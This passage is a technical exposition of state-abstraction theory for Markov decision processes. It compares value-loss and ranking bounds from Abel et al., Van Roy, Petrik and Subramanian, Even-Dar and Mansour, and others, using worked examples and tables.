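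If $L$ is the largest shortfall over all states, then $L \le 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma L$, and therefore $L \le 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

In *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, Zhou and Mannor (2025) extend $Q^*$-similarity to a family of MDPs and look for a small set of actions that serves all of them. Their theorem on merged states has a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it bounds the expected loss from one choice followed by optimal play. Bounding the return of a policy that repeats such choices would also require the third step.

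### A ranking guarantee that outlasts the return guarantee

The first step gives a margin guarantee. Every abstract value is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true optimal value, so the abstract MDP correctly orders any two states whose optimal values differ by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same holds for any two actions ranked by $Q^*$, even in different states. The third step guarantees only that one policy is near-optimal.

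With $\gamma = 0.95$, no return can exceed 20, and the two guarantees compare as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Margin for states and actions | Bound on value loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

The bound on value loss is already weak at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where it allows the policy to lose 8 of a possible 20. It becomes vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.025 here. The margin guarantee stays informative until $\varepsilon$ reaches ½, whatever the discount factor. So for tolerances from 0.025 to 0.5, planning with merged states provably gets the sign of large differences in $Q^*$ right, but the value-loss bound does not rule out the worst possible policy.

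The margin does not extend to policies. In an earlier example, an exact $Q^*$-irrelevant merge ($\varepsilon = 0$) reversed the ranking of two policies whose values differed by 0.1, so a margin that guarantees the ranking of policies cannot shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$.

The actual errors are often far smaller than the bounds. Suppose a weak lift in the warehouse does only slight damage, so that unloading with a low battery gives a reward of 0.98 instead of 0.6, and we merge the two dock states with equal weights. Their action values differ by at most 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the theorem bounds the error in any abstract value by 0.04 and the value loss by 0.16. The merged dock has value $0.99/0.875 \approx 1.131$, while the true values are 1.143 and 1.123, and the lifted policy is optimal. With the original reward of 0.6, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and the value-loss bound is 3.2, which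 is above the ceiling of 2, but the lifted policy is still optimal.

The square in the bound is nevertheless necessary. The next example has five states, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The choice of action matters only in state $x$.

| State | Reward | Next state | $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, action $a$ | 0.5 | $w$ | 5 |
| $x$, action $b$ | 0.15 | $y$ | |
| $w$ | 0.5 | $w$ | 5 |
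| $v$ | 0.48 | $w$ | 4.98 |
| $y$ | 0.5 | $x$ | 5 |
| $z$ | 0.52 | $y$ | 5.02 |

Suppose we merge $w$ with $v$ and $y$ with $z$, and put all the weight on $v$ and $z$, which the definition of cell weights permits. The first cell then seems to give a reward of 0.48 at every step, for a value of 4.8, and the second a reward of 0.52, for a value of 5.2. Both values are wrong by 0.2, the full $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In $x$, the estimated value of action $a$ is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 4.8 = 4.82$ and that of action $b$ is $0.15 + 0.9 \times 5.2 = 4.83$, so the planner picks $b$. That choice loses 0.35, just under the limit of 0.4. Since $y$ leads back to $x$, the lifted policy loses 0.35 at every second step, a total of $0.35/(1-0.81) \approx 1.84$, compared with the theorem's bound of 4. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss in examples of this kind reaches half the bound.

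With equal weights, the same planner would choose $a$. The theorem holds for all weights, so it has to cover the worst of them.

### Merging by the shape of the action values

Abel and colleagues reduce their other three criteria to this one, by showing that states which are similar in some other respect must also have similar $Q^*$. One criterion is similarity of rewards and transitions. The other two turn the optimal action values of a state into a probability distribution over actions and compare the distributions. The multinomial version divides each value by the total, and the Boltzmann version exponentiates first:

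$$p_s(a) = \frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\sum_b Q^*(s,b)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_s(a) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

Two states may share a cell if their probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. Both versions also assume that the normalising terms (the denominators) of merged states differ by at most $k\varepsilon$ for some constant $k$.

For the multinomial version the reduction is sound. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the two denominators and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the two probabilities of action $a$. Then

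$$Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a) = M_1(p_1 - p_2) + p_2(M_1 - M_2).$$

With $|A|$ actions, $M_1$ is at most $|A|/(1-\gamma)$, so the action values differ by at most $\varepsilon\,(|A|/(1-\gamma) + k)$. Putting this in place of $\varepsilon$ in the $Q^*$ bound gives a value loss of at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\left(\frac{|A|}{1-\gamma} + k\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This criterion is demanding. With two actions, $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor in brackets is 41, and the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0006.

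The Boltzmann bound is almost the same, with $\varepsilon k + k$ in place of $k$, but its proof has a gap. To convert exponentials back to action values, Abel and colleagues replace $e^x$ with $1 + x$. The approximation is good near zero, but $Q^*$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. At $x = 20$, $1 + x$ is 21 and $e^x$ is about 485 million. The proof includes the approximation errors for a few lines but omits them from the final inequality.

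Two states can violate that inequality. In the first, action $c$ has value 19 and action $a$ has value 0. In the second, $a$ has value 10 and $c$ has a value very slightly below 19, chosen so that the two denominators are equal and $k$ can be zero. The probability of $a$ is practically zero in the first state and 0.00012 in the second, because $e^{10}$ is tiny compared with $e^{19}$. The states therefore qualify for merging at $\varepsilon = 0.0002$. The inequality limits the difference between their action values to $0.0002 \times 2 \times 20 = 0.008$, but the values of $a$ differ by 10.

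The example refutes the claim about action values but not the bound on value loss, because both states have the same best action. However, the claim about action values is the one that matters for a ranking, and any single number for $a$ in the merged cell is wrong by at least 5 in one of the two states.

A valid version follows from the fact that $e^x$ has a slope of at least 1 for $x \ge 0$. Action values can then differ by no more than their exponentials, which gives

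$$|Q^*(s_1,a) - Q^*(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon\left(|A|\,e^{1/(1-\gamma)} + k\right).$$

With two actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the resulting bound on value loss is vacuous unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Ishibashi and colleagues also get factors exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$ when they extend the Boltzmann criterion to games.

### Equal distributions without equal values

What would the Boltzmann criterion preserve without the assumption on normalising terms? If two states have exactly the same distribution, they agree on the order of their actions, and even on the differences, because

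$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) = \ln \frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(b)}.$$

Two states can have the same distribution over actions but different optimal values. For example, action values of 1 and 0 give the same distribution as values of 11 and 10, so the best value can be 1 in one state and 11 in the other. The distribution determines the order of actions within each state but not the order of the states.

Similar Boltzmann distributions are not enough for planning. All actions are equally good within each of the two rooms that misled the planner under $\pi^*$-irrelevance, the prize room and the empty room, so the rooms have equal Boltzmann distributions. Merging them satisfies the criterion with $\varepsilon = 0$, but the lifted policy still loses 0.4. Only the assumption on normalising terms rules out this merge.

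Abel and colleagues find the Boltzmann family attractive because it can merge states whose action values have similar ratios but different magnitudes, although the Boltzmann distribution actually depends on differences and the multinomial one on ratios. The assumption that the denominators differ by at most $k\varepsilon$ rules out most such merges. For the states with action values (1, 0) and (11, 10), the denominators are about 3.7 and 81,901, so $k\varepsilon$ must be at least 81,897, which makes the bound useless.

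If the distributions are only approximately equal, even the order of actions can differ between the two states. Two actions must keep their order if their probabilities in one state differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, but they can come in either order if both probabilities are below $\varepsilon$. These are the inferior actions, and their order matters when a better one becomes unavailable.

### The 2016 experiments

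Abel and colleagues tested the $Q^*$ criterion on five problems with $\gamma = 0.95$. For each value of $\varepsilon$, they solved the ground problem, went through its states in random order and put each into a cell wherever the criterion allowed. They weighted the states within each cell equally. They recorded the number of cells and the return of the lifted policy from the initial state. They averaged these results over 200 trials per setting for Taxi and the random problem, and over 20 for the others.

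| Problem | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NChain | 10 states in a row; the agent advances towards a reward of 1 or goes back to the start for 0.2; 20% of moves have the opposite effect | fewer states, optimal behaviour kept |
| Upworld | grid 10 high and 4 wide, with reward only at the top | 40 states reduce to 10 at $\varepsilon = 0$ with no loss |
| Taxi | 626 states; the agent fetches and delivers passengers | value kept up to about $\varepsilon = 0.025$, then lost along with further states |
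| Minefield | grid 10 high and 4 wide, with 5 mines and a 1% chance of slipping | fewer states, behaviour very nearly optimal |
| Random MDP | 100 states, 3 actions, each leading to one of two random states | states and value both fall smoothly |

The paper attributes the difference between Taxi and the random problem to how many good policies each has. In Taxi, if a merge hides information needed to deliver the passenger, the agent can't reach the goal and earns nothing. The random problem has many near-optimal policies, so when merging removes one, others remain.

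The theorem explains little of this success. The merged problems that the paper illustrates use $\varepsilon = 0.03$ for Taxi and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for the others. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound on value loss is 24 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 400 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, both above the ceiling of 20. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the margin for states and actions is also 20, so neither guarantee is informative. The good results must come from the structure of the problems, the equal weights or luck in the grouping, none of which the theorem takes into account.

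The theorem bounds value loss, which is the largest shortfall over all states, but Abel and colleagues' experiments report only the return from one initial state. They also did not check any ranking. They solved each problem before merging its states, so the tests show how far a problem can shrink but not whether shrinking it saves work.

### Van Roy's chain

Approximate value iteration is an older way to use merged states. Van Roy approximates the optimal long-run cost with a single number for each cell. The algorithm repeatedly updates each state's cost by looking one step ahead, then replaces the results in each cell with their weighted average. When the numbers stop changing, the agent uses *one-step lookahead* to choose actions. In each ground state, it picks the action with the lowest sum of true immediate cost and discounted approximate cost of the next state.

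Let $e$ be the smallest error that any cell-constant function could achieve, which is half the range of true optimal costs in the widest cell. The bound comes in two parts. The algorithm's numbers are within $2e/(1-\gamma)$ of the true optimal costs. Acting by lookahead on numbers with error $d$ loses at most $2\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. Together these give

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

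Van Roy proves that this bound is sharp. For any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and any error $e$, there is a problem in which equal weights lead to a loss arbitrarily close to the bound, which is 36 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$. His example has equal numbers of odd and even states, with the odd states in one cell and the even states in the other. The version below leaves out the small random resets that he includes so that every state can reach every other.

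| State | Immediate cost | Next state | Optimal long-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, leave | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, stay | $\kappa$ | 2 | |
| other odd states | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| other even states | −0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |

The only decision is in state 2, where the right choice is to leave, at no cost. But nearly all the odd states cost 0.2 and lead to an odd state, so with equal weights the odd cell appears to cost 0.2 in every period, a total of about 2. The even cell appears to cost −0.2 in every period, a total of about −2. The agent therefore estimates the total cost from state 2 as $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ if it leaves and $\kappa - 1.8$ if it stays. It stays whenever $\kappa$ is below 3.6, and incurs a cost of $\kappa$ in every period. As $\kappa$ approaches 3.6, its actual total cost approaches $3.6/0.1 = 36$. With $\kappa = 3.5$, 1,000 states in each cell are enough to make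 the agent stay, and the loss is 35.

These figures are in the example's own units. Immediate costs range from −0.2 to 3.6, so the values of any two policies can differ by at most 38, and the agent's loss is close to that maximum.

The scores don't reverse the order of any two states. True costs run from −0.2 to 0 in the even cell and from 0 to 0.2 in the odd cell, and the scores correctly rank the even cell ahead. So the loss can be nearly maximal even when the scores are guaranteed not to reverse any pair of states. Lookahead adds the score of the next state to an immediate cost, so the differences between scores must have the right size as well as the right sign. Here the scores of the two cells differ by about 4, while no two true costs differ by more than 0.4.

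Unlike a lifted policy, a lookahead policy can act differently in two states of the same cell, because it uses the true rewards and transitions of the agent's current ground state. In the earlier pair of states where actions $a$ and $b$ swap rewards, the optimal values agree, so merging the states gives $e = 0$ and lookahead remains optimal, while any deterministic lifted policy errs in one of them. With lookahead, however, the agent needs the full model whenever it acts. The bound from Abel and colleagues requires similar values for every action, but the agent then needs to know only its cell.

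If a merge satisfies their criterion, $V^*$ varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within a cell, so $e$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ and Van Roy's bound becomes $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Access to the full model improves the worst-case guarantee only by a factor of $\gamma$.

### Weights that follow the policy

In the chain, equal weights let states that the agent rarely or never visits determine the scores. The agent spends its time in state 1 or state 2 under either policy, but those two states have almost no weight in their cells.

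Van Roy's remedy is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. In the chain, with resets sufficiently rare, nearly all the weight then falls on states 1 and 2. Both cells get scores close to zero, leaving scores about 0 and staying about $\kappa$, so the agent leaves. In general, if the weights match the resulting policy and every cell contains some visited state, then

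$$\text{average loss over visited states} \le \frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the bound is 1.8 instead of 36. It has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it no longer guarantees a small loss in every state, because the left-hand side is now an average in which rarely visited states have little weight. This distinction matters less as $\gamma$ approaches 1, since a patient agent's loss per period no longer depends on where it starts.

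Sometimes no weights match the policy that results from them. Van Roy shows that matching weights always exist if the agent randomises its actions slightly, which adds a small term to the bound.

This kind of weighting makes the scores accurate for the states the current policy visits, but it moves the errors to other states, where the scores may be poor. This matters if someone later uses the scores to rank a policy that visits those other states.

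### Planning against the worst weights

Another remedy, from *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014), does not require good weights. The planner assumes that, for every cell and action, an adversary picks the weights that make the outcome look worst. A parameter limits how far the adversary may move from some given weights. At one extreme the weights stay fixed, which is ordinary aggregation, and at the other the adversary may put all the weight on any one state.

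With a completely free adversary, the return of the resulting policy falls short of the best cell-constant policy by at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma},$$

where $e$ is now the smallest error with which a cell-constant function can approximate the value function of that best cell-constant policy. Compared with $4\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$ for ordinary aggregation, this removes a whole factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Petrik and Subramanian show that no smaller bound holds in general.

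The proof depends on the pessimistic return of a policy never exceeding its true return, because the weights that describe the policy's actual visits are among those the adversary could have picked. Write $\rho$ for true return and $\rho^-$ for pessimistic return, let $\pi^*$ be the best cell-constant policy, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy with the highest pessimistic return. Then

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\tilde\pi) \le \rho(\pi^*) - \rho^-(\tilde\pi) \le \rho(\pi^*) - \rho^-(\pi^*).$$

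The right-hand side involves only $\pi^*$. Errors in the scores of bad policies do no harm, because pessimism can understate a policy's value but never overstate it. It remains to bound how much pessimism can understate the value of $\pi^*$. We take the cell-constant function that is within $e$ of the value function of $\pi^*$ and lower it everywhere by $e(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. Following $\pi^*$ for one step from any ground state then gives at least the lowered function's value at that state, whichever state the adversary picks, so the lowered function is a lower bound on the pessimistic value. It lies below the true value by at most $e + e(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 2e/(1-\gamma)$.

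In Van Roy's chain with $\kappa = 3.5$, the pessimistic cost of the odd cell is 0.2 per period, or 2 in total, so leaving costs at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the planner stays, the adversary puts all the weight on state 2, for a total cost of 35. The planner therefore leaves, which is optimal, and the bound is 2 instead of 36.

Pessimism does not reduce the loss caused by cells that are too coarse. The total loss is the gap between the optimal policy and the best cell-constant policy, plus the gap that the theorem bounds. In the warehouse, every deterministic cell-constant policy earns no reward when it starts at the shelf with a low battery, so the first gap is the entire loss there.

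The pessimistic returns do not rank policies reliably either, because Petrik and Subramanian protect the final choice by giving up accuracy in the other scores. Each return is a lower bound, and how far it falls below the policy's true return depends on how well the cells represent that policy. A good policy that the cells represent badly can therefore score below a mediocre one that they represent well.

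### Two players

Ishibashi and colleagues extend $Q^*$-similarity to zero-sum Markov games, in which two players act at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of a state becomes its minimax value, which is what each player can secure against a perfect opponent. States may share a cell if their minimax values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of actions. The players then take an equilibrium of the abstract game, which is a pair of policies that neither player would gain by departing from, and use it in the ground game.

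The measure of failure is the duality gap. It compares what the first player could get by answering the second player's policy perfectly with what the first player would be left with if the second player did the same. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium. Ishibashi and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$\frac{12\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The first step is the same as in the single-player case. Abstract and ground minimax values differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the margin guarantee for states carries over, with pairs of actions in place of single actions. Later steps must account for an opponent who sees the ground state and exploits distinctions that merging removes.

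The cube comes from the way the proof combines its steps, and a more direct route avoids it. Suppose the second player uses the lifted policy and the first player answers it perfectly in the ground game. Let $M$ be the largest amount by which the resulting action values exceed the abstract ones. The first player's value in any state then exceeds the abstract value by at most $M$. Following both one step ahead, we have an initial difference between ground and abstract minimax values of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a second difference of at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the next state, and a remainder of at most $\gamma M$. So

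$$M \le \frac{(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma M, \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same holds with the players exchanged, and the two together bound the duality gap by $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, twice the single-player bound.

The test game is a simple form of soccer on a 4 × 5 grid with 760 states and $\gamma = 0.9$. The game was solved, its states were merged greedily, and both players were trained on the abstract game for a million steps. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 2, the number of abstract states fell almost linearly from 760 to 1. The duality gap stayed close to that of the unmerged game for $\varepsilon$ below 0.6 and became much larger beyond that, often because the players repeated the same moves without making progress.

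As in the 2016 experiments, merging states worked better than theory can explain. A goal is worth 1 to the scorer and −1 to the opponent, so the value loss can't exceed 2. At this discount factor, the published bound on the loss is $12{,}000\,\varepsilon$. The shorter argument gives $400\,\varepsilon$, which is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005. The smallest positive $\varepsilon$ in the experiment was 0.1, so neither bound is informative for any positive $\varepsilon$ tested.

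### Learning error and abstraction error

The bounds so far assume that the planner solves the abstract problem exactly. In practice it stops early, and some of its error comes from unfinished planning instead of from merging. A theorem from June 2026, in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, separates the two. Let $\bar V$ be any current estimate of the cell values. Then for every ground state,

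$$|\bar V(\phi(s)) - V^*(s)| \le \frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The learning error is the largest change that one more round of updating would make to $\bar V$, so the planner can measure it as it goes. The abstraction error measures how different merged states are in their rewards and transitions, after matching each action in one state with its closest counterpart in the other. (The paper also allows a state to belong partly to several cells. The formula above is the case of ordinary cells.)

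The proof uses the fact that any value estimate differs from the true optimal values by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change a one-step update makes to it. An update in the ground problem changes the estimate because the cell values have not yet converged and because states in the same cell would be updated to different values. Each of the two terms bounds one of these effects.

The update behind this theorem picks the best action in each ground state and then averages over the cell, whereas the abstract MDP averages first and then picks one action for the whole cell. Van Roy's algorithm uses the same order as the update, so for ordinary cells, zero learning error gives his approximate values rather than those of the abstract MDP.

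The result guarantees the correct order for states whose values differ by more than a certain margin, but it does not bound any policy's return. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the abstraction error is 0.05 and the learning error is 0.2. Each estimated value is then within 2.5 of the true value, so the estimates correctly order states whose values differ by more than 5. Reducing the learning error to 0.05 lowers this margin to 2. Further planning can at best reduce it to 1, the margin due to the abstraction error alone. The paper's rule is to plan with coarse cells until the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, and then to refine the cells.

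In tests on three small control problems, agents following this rule reached the optimal return while retaining 32%, 16% and 13% of the information in the full set of states and actions. Exact bisimulation could not compress any of the three. The compression came partly from merging actions as well as states, and partly from allowing errors in value that don't affect the optimal policy. These errors don't reduce the return, but they can change the ranking of everything else. The theorem's margin also doesn't automatically apply to these agents, because the algorithm controls an average error instead of the worst-case abstraction error, which takes a lot of computation to find.

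## Merging states with similar rewards and transitions

A planner cannot tell whether two states have similar optimal action values until it has solved the problem that merging should simplify. Rewards and transition probabilities are available from the start, so Abel and colleagues also define a criterion that uses only these. Write $T(s,a,c)$ for the probability that action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ into cell $c$. Two states may share a cell if, for every action and every cell,

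$$|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |T(s_1,a,c)-T(s_2,a,c)| \le \varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is model-irrelevance, or bisimulation.

### The 2016 bound

With $|S|$ ground states, the published bound on the value loss of the lifted policy is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 states, the bound is about 15,200, although no return can exceed 20. It becomes informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000013.

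The proof reduces the problem to $Q^*$-similarity. Let $B$ be the largest difference in $Q^*$ between two merged states for the same action. Immediate rewards contribute at most $\varepsilon$. For the next step, the proof allows an error of $\varepsilon$ in the probability of reaching each cell, multiplies it by the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and adds up over the cells, of which there are at most $|S|$:

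$$B \le \varepsilon + \frac{\gamma |S| \varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The state count therefore appears in the bound because $\varepsilon$ is added once per cell. Substituting $B$ into the $Q^*$ bound, $2B/(1-\gamma)^2$, gives the other two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The inequality for $B$ is not valid in general, because it ignores differences in value between the ground states inside a cell. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ and three states. State $g$ pays 1 forever, so it is worth 20. State $s_1$ pays nothing, moves to $g$ with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. State $s_2$ pays nothing and never leaves. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ may share a cell, and the formula limits the difference between their values to $0.01 \times 2.9/0.05 = 0.58$. But $s_2$ is worth 0, and the value of $s_1$ satisfies

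$$V^*(s_1) = 0.95\,\big[0.01 \times 20 + 0.99\,V^*(s_1)\big],$$

which gives 3.19. The difference builds up because an agent in $s_1$ gets a new chance of reaching $g$ at every step. The published bound on value loss is still true, since a correct argument gives a smaller one.

### Adding up the differences in transitions

A tighter proof could not remove the dependence on the number of cells. Even-Dar and Mansour show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that if the criterion checks each cell separately, the loss can be nearly maximal however small $\varepsilon$ is. Here is a simplified version of their example, with $\gamma = 0.95$.

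An agent chooses between two halls. The left hall leads at random to one of 100 rooms, each of which leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The right hall leads at random to one of 100 other rooms, all of which lead to a state that gives no reward. If every room has its own cell, the two halls differ by only 0.01 in the probability of reaching any one cell, so they may share a cell at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The abstract MDP then assigns the two choices equal value, and a planner that breaks the tie in favor of the right hall loses $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17.1 out of a maximum of 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$. With a million rooms on each side, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.000001 and the loss stays the same.

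Even-Dar and Mansour's remedy is to add up the absolute differences over all cells. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest total difference in their transitions:

$$\sum_c |T(s_1,a,c) - T(s_2,a,c)| \le \varepsilon_P .$$

The total lies between 0 and 2. For the two halls it is 2, so a small $\varepsilon_P$ rules out merging them.

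### A bound for every cell-constant policy

Total differences lead to a bound with no state count and one power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ fewer. Let $\pi$ be a cell-constant policy, with true value $V^\pi(s)$ and abstract value $\bar V^\pi(c)$. For a state $s$ in cell $c$, where $\pi$ takes action $a$, the gap between the two values has three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^\pi(s) - \bar V^\pi(c) ={}& R(s,a) - \bar R(c,a) \\
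&+ \gamma \sum_{c'} \big[T(s,a,c') - \bar T(c,a,c')\big]\, \bar V^\pi(c') \\
&+ \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\big[V^\pi(s') - \bar V^\pi(\phi(s'))\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The reward error on the first line is at most $\varepsilon_R$, because a weighted average of the cell's rewards lies within $\varepsilon_R$ of each of them. The second line is the effect of sending the agent to the wrong cells. Whatever probability some cells gain, others lose, so at most $\varepsilon_P/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this line is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(2(1-\gamma))$. The last line is the same gap one step later. If $M$ is the largest gap over all states, then

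$$M \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le D = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

The same calculation, taking the best action at each step, shows that the optimal values of the two problems also differ by at most $D$. The lifted policy's true value is within $D$ of the abstract optimum, which is within $D$ of the true optimum, so the policy loses at most $2D$.

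With $\varepsilon_R = \varepsilon_P = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the bracket is $0.01 + 0.095 = 0.105$, so $D = 2.1$ and the value loss is at most 4.2. This bound can't be compared directly with 15,200, because a tolerance of 0.01 for the total difference is much stricter than 0.01 for each cell. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per cell guarantees only that the total is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of cells. The table uses this conversion, with $\gamma = 0.95$, 100 ground states and a reward tolerance of 0.01 throughout.

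| Condition on transitions | Method | Bound on value loss |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0.01 per cell | 2016 bound | 15,200 |
| at most 0.01 per cell, 100 cells | $2D$ with $\varepsilon_P = 1$ | 380 |
| at most 0.01 per cell, 5 cells | $2D$ with $\varepsilon_P = 0.05$ | 19.4 |
| at most 0.01 in total | $2D$ with $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$ | 4.2 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing each policy directly with its own abstract value. Merged states whose models are this similar have optimal action values within $D$ of each other, so we could also have used the $Q^*$ bound. That would have given $2D/(1-\gamma)^2 = 1{,}680$, because the $Q^*$ bound covers the case where the values are wrong and the planner makes the worst resulting mistake at every step.

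Even-Dar and Mansour had proved both halves of this result, but with a transition term twice as large, so their formulas give 4 in place of 2.1 and 8 in place of 4.2. They also proved that finding the smallest abstraction within a given tolerance is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. Their own efficient algorithm returns either an exact abstraction with up to $2\sqrt{|S|}$ times as many cells as the smallest approximate one, or an abstraction with no more cells than the smallest but up to $\sqrt{|S|}$ times the error. For 100 states, the second option could raise the bound from 4.2 to 42, which is vacuous.

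The formula for $D$ leaves little room for improvement. In the example with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $g$, the total difference is 0.02, so $D$ is 3.8. If all the weight is on $s_2$, the merged cell has an abstract value of 0, and the error at $s_1$ is 3.19. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study episodes of a fixed length $H$ without discounting, where the corresponding quantity is

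$$H\varepsilon_R + \tfrac12 H^2 \varepsilon_P .$$

This quantity bounds the gap between abstract and true value for every policy that is constant on each cell. It is also a bound, tight up to a constant factor, on the value an agent can lose per episode by treating each cell as a single state. The episode length $H$ plays the role that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays in discounted problems. With $H = 20$ and reward and transition errors both at 0.01, the bound is 2.2. In the worst case, any learner that acts through the abstraction keeps incurring a loss of this order in every episode, however much experience it has.

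### Ranking policies

Every cell-constant policy has an abstract value within $D$ of its true value. By the $2\delta$ lemma, the abstract MDP therefore correctly ranks any two such policies that start in the same state if their true returns differ by more than $2D$, which is 4.2 in the example above. This includes randomised policies that use the same action probabilities throughout each cell. The same margin applies to ranking states by $V^*$ and actions by $Q^*$.

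$Q^*$-similarity gives no such guarantee for policies, because it does not limit what happens after a mistake. When merged states have similar rewards and transitions, a mistake has similar consequences in each of them. Like any margin guarantee, this one still holds if a safety rule forbids some of the cell-constant policies, so the planner loses at most $2D$ relative to the best policy that remains.

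The theory does not guarantee the ranking of policies that distinguish between merged states, even if the merge is exact. Suppose that in both $s_1$ and $s_2$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1, action $b$ gives 0, and the task then ends. One policy takes $a$ in $s_1$ and $b$ in $s_2$, and another does the reverse. Starting from $s_1$, the first policy gets 1 and the second gets 0. If we represent each policy in the abstract MDP by averaging its choices with equal weights, both become "take $a$ half the time" and tie at 0.5. The theory guarantees only that the value of such policies exceeds the abstract optimum by at most $D$, which is true of every policy.

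### Errors in the states that a policy visits

To derive $D$, we assumed the largest error at every step. A less pessimistic version averages the errors over the states that the policy visits. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $e_R(s)$ and $e_P(s)$ be the differences there between the true rewards and transitions and the abstract ones. The policy's abstract return is then wrong by at most

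$$D_\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^\pi(s) \left[ e_R(s) + \frac{\gamma\, e_P(s)}{2(1-\gamma)} \right].$$

Suppose the only error is a reward that is wrong by 0.5 in states the policy visits 1% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.95$, $D$ is then 10, but $D_\pi$ is 0.1. Two cell-constant policies are certain to be ranked correctly if their returns differ by more than the sum of their own errors. Comparisons between policies that stay in well-modelled states can therefore be reliable, but a policy that mostly visits badly merged states may get a score that is much too high.

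*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* uses errors of this kind to bound the loss of the lifted policy. The bound is the sum of two averages of these errors, one over the states that the optimal policy visits and one over those that the lifted policy visits. It does not include the number of states, and it has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the 2016 bound. However, nobody knows which states the optimal policy visits before solving the problem, so the bound is more useful for explaining why a coarse abstraction can work than for certifying one in advance.

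The paper is mainly about transfer from small tasks to larger ones. Its example is the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent learns after each step only whether it has moved closer to the goal or farther away. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much farther out in testing. An agent that remembered the best action for each position would learn nothing about the outer positions, but one that groups its histories by direction of travel needs only eight groups, which work equally well at any distance.

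The transfer bound adds another source of error, the difference between the abstract MDPs in training and testing. The two can differ even if the ground transitions and rewards stay the same, because new starting points change how often the agent visits each ground state within a cell, and so change the cell's average transitions and rewards. A coarse reward model has the same weakness when the mix of ground states differs between its training data and its later use.

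Fewer cells can reduce the total error. With $N$ cells and $T$ steps of training, the bound includes the term

$$\frac{N-1}{T+N-1}$$

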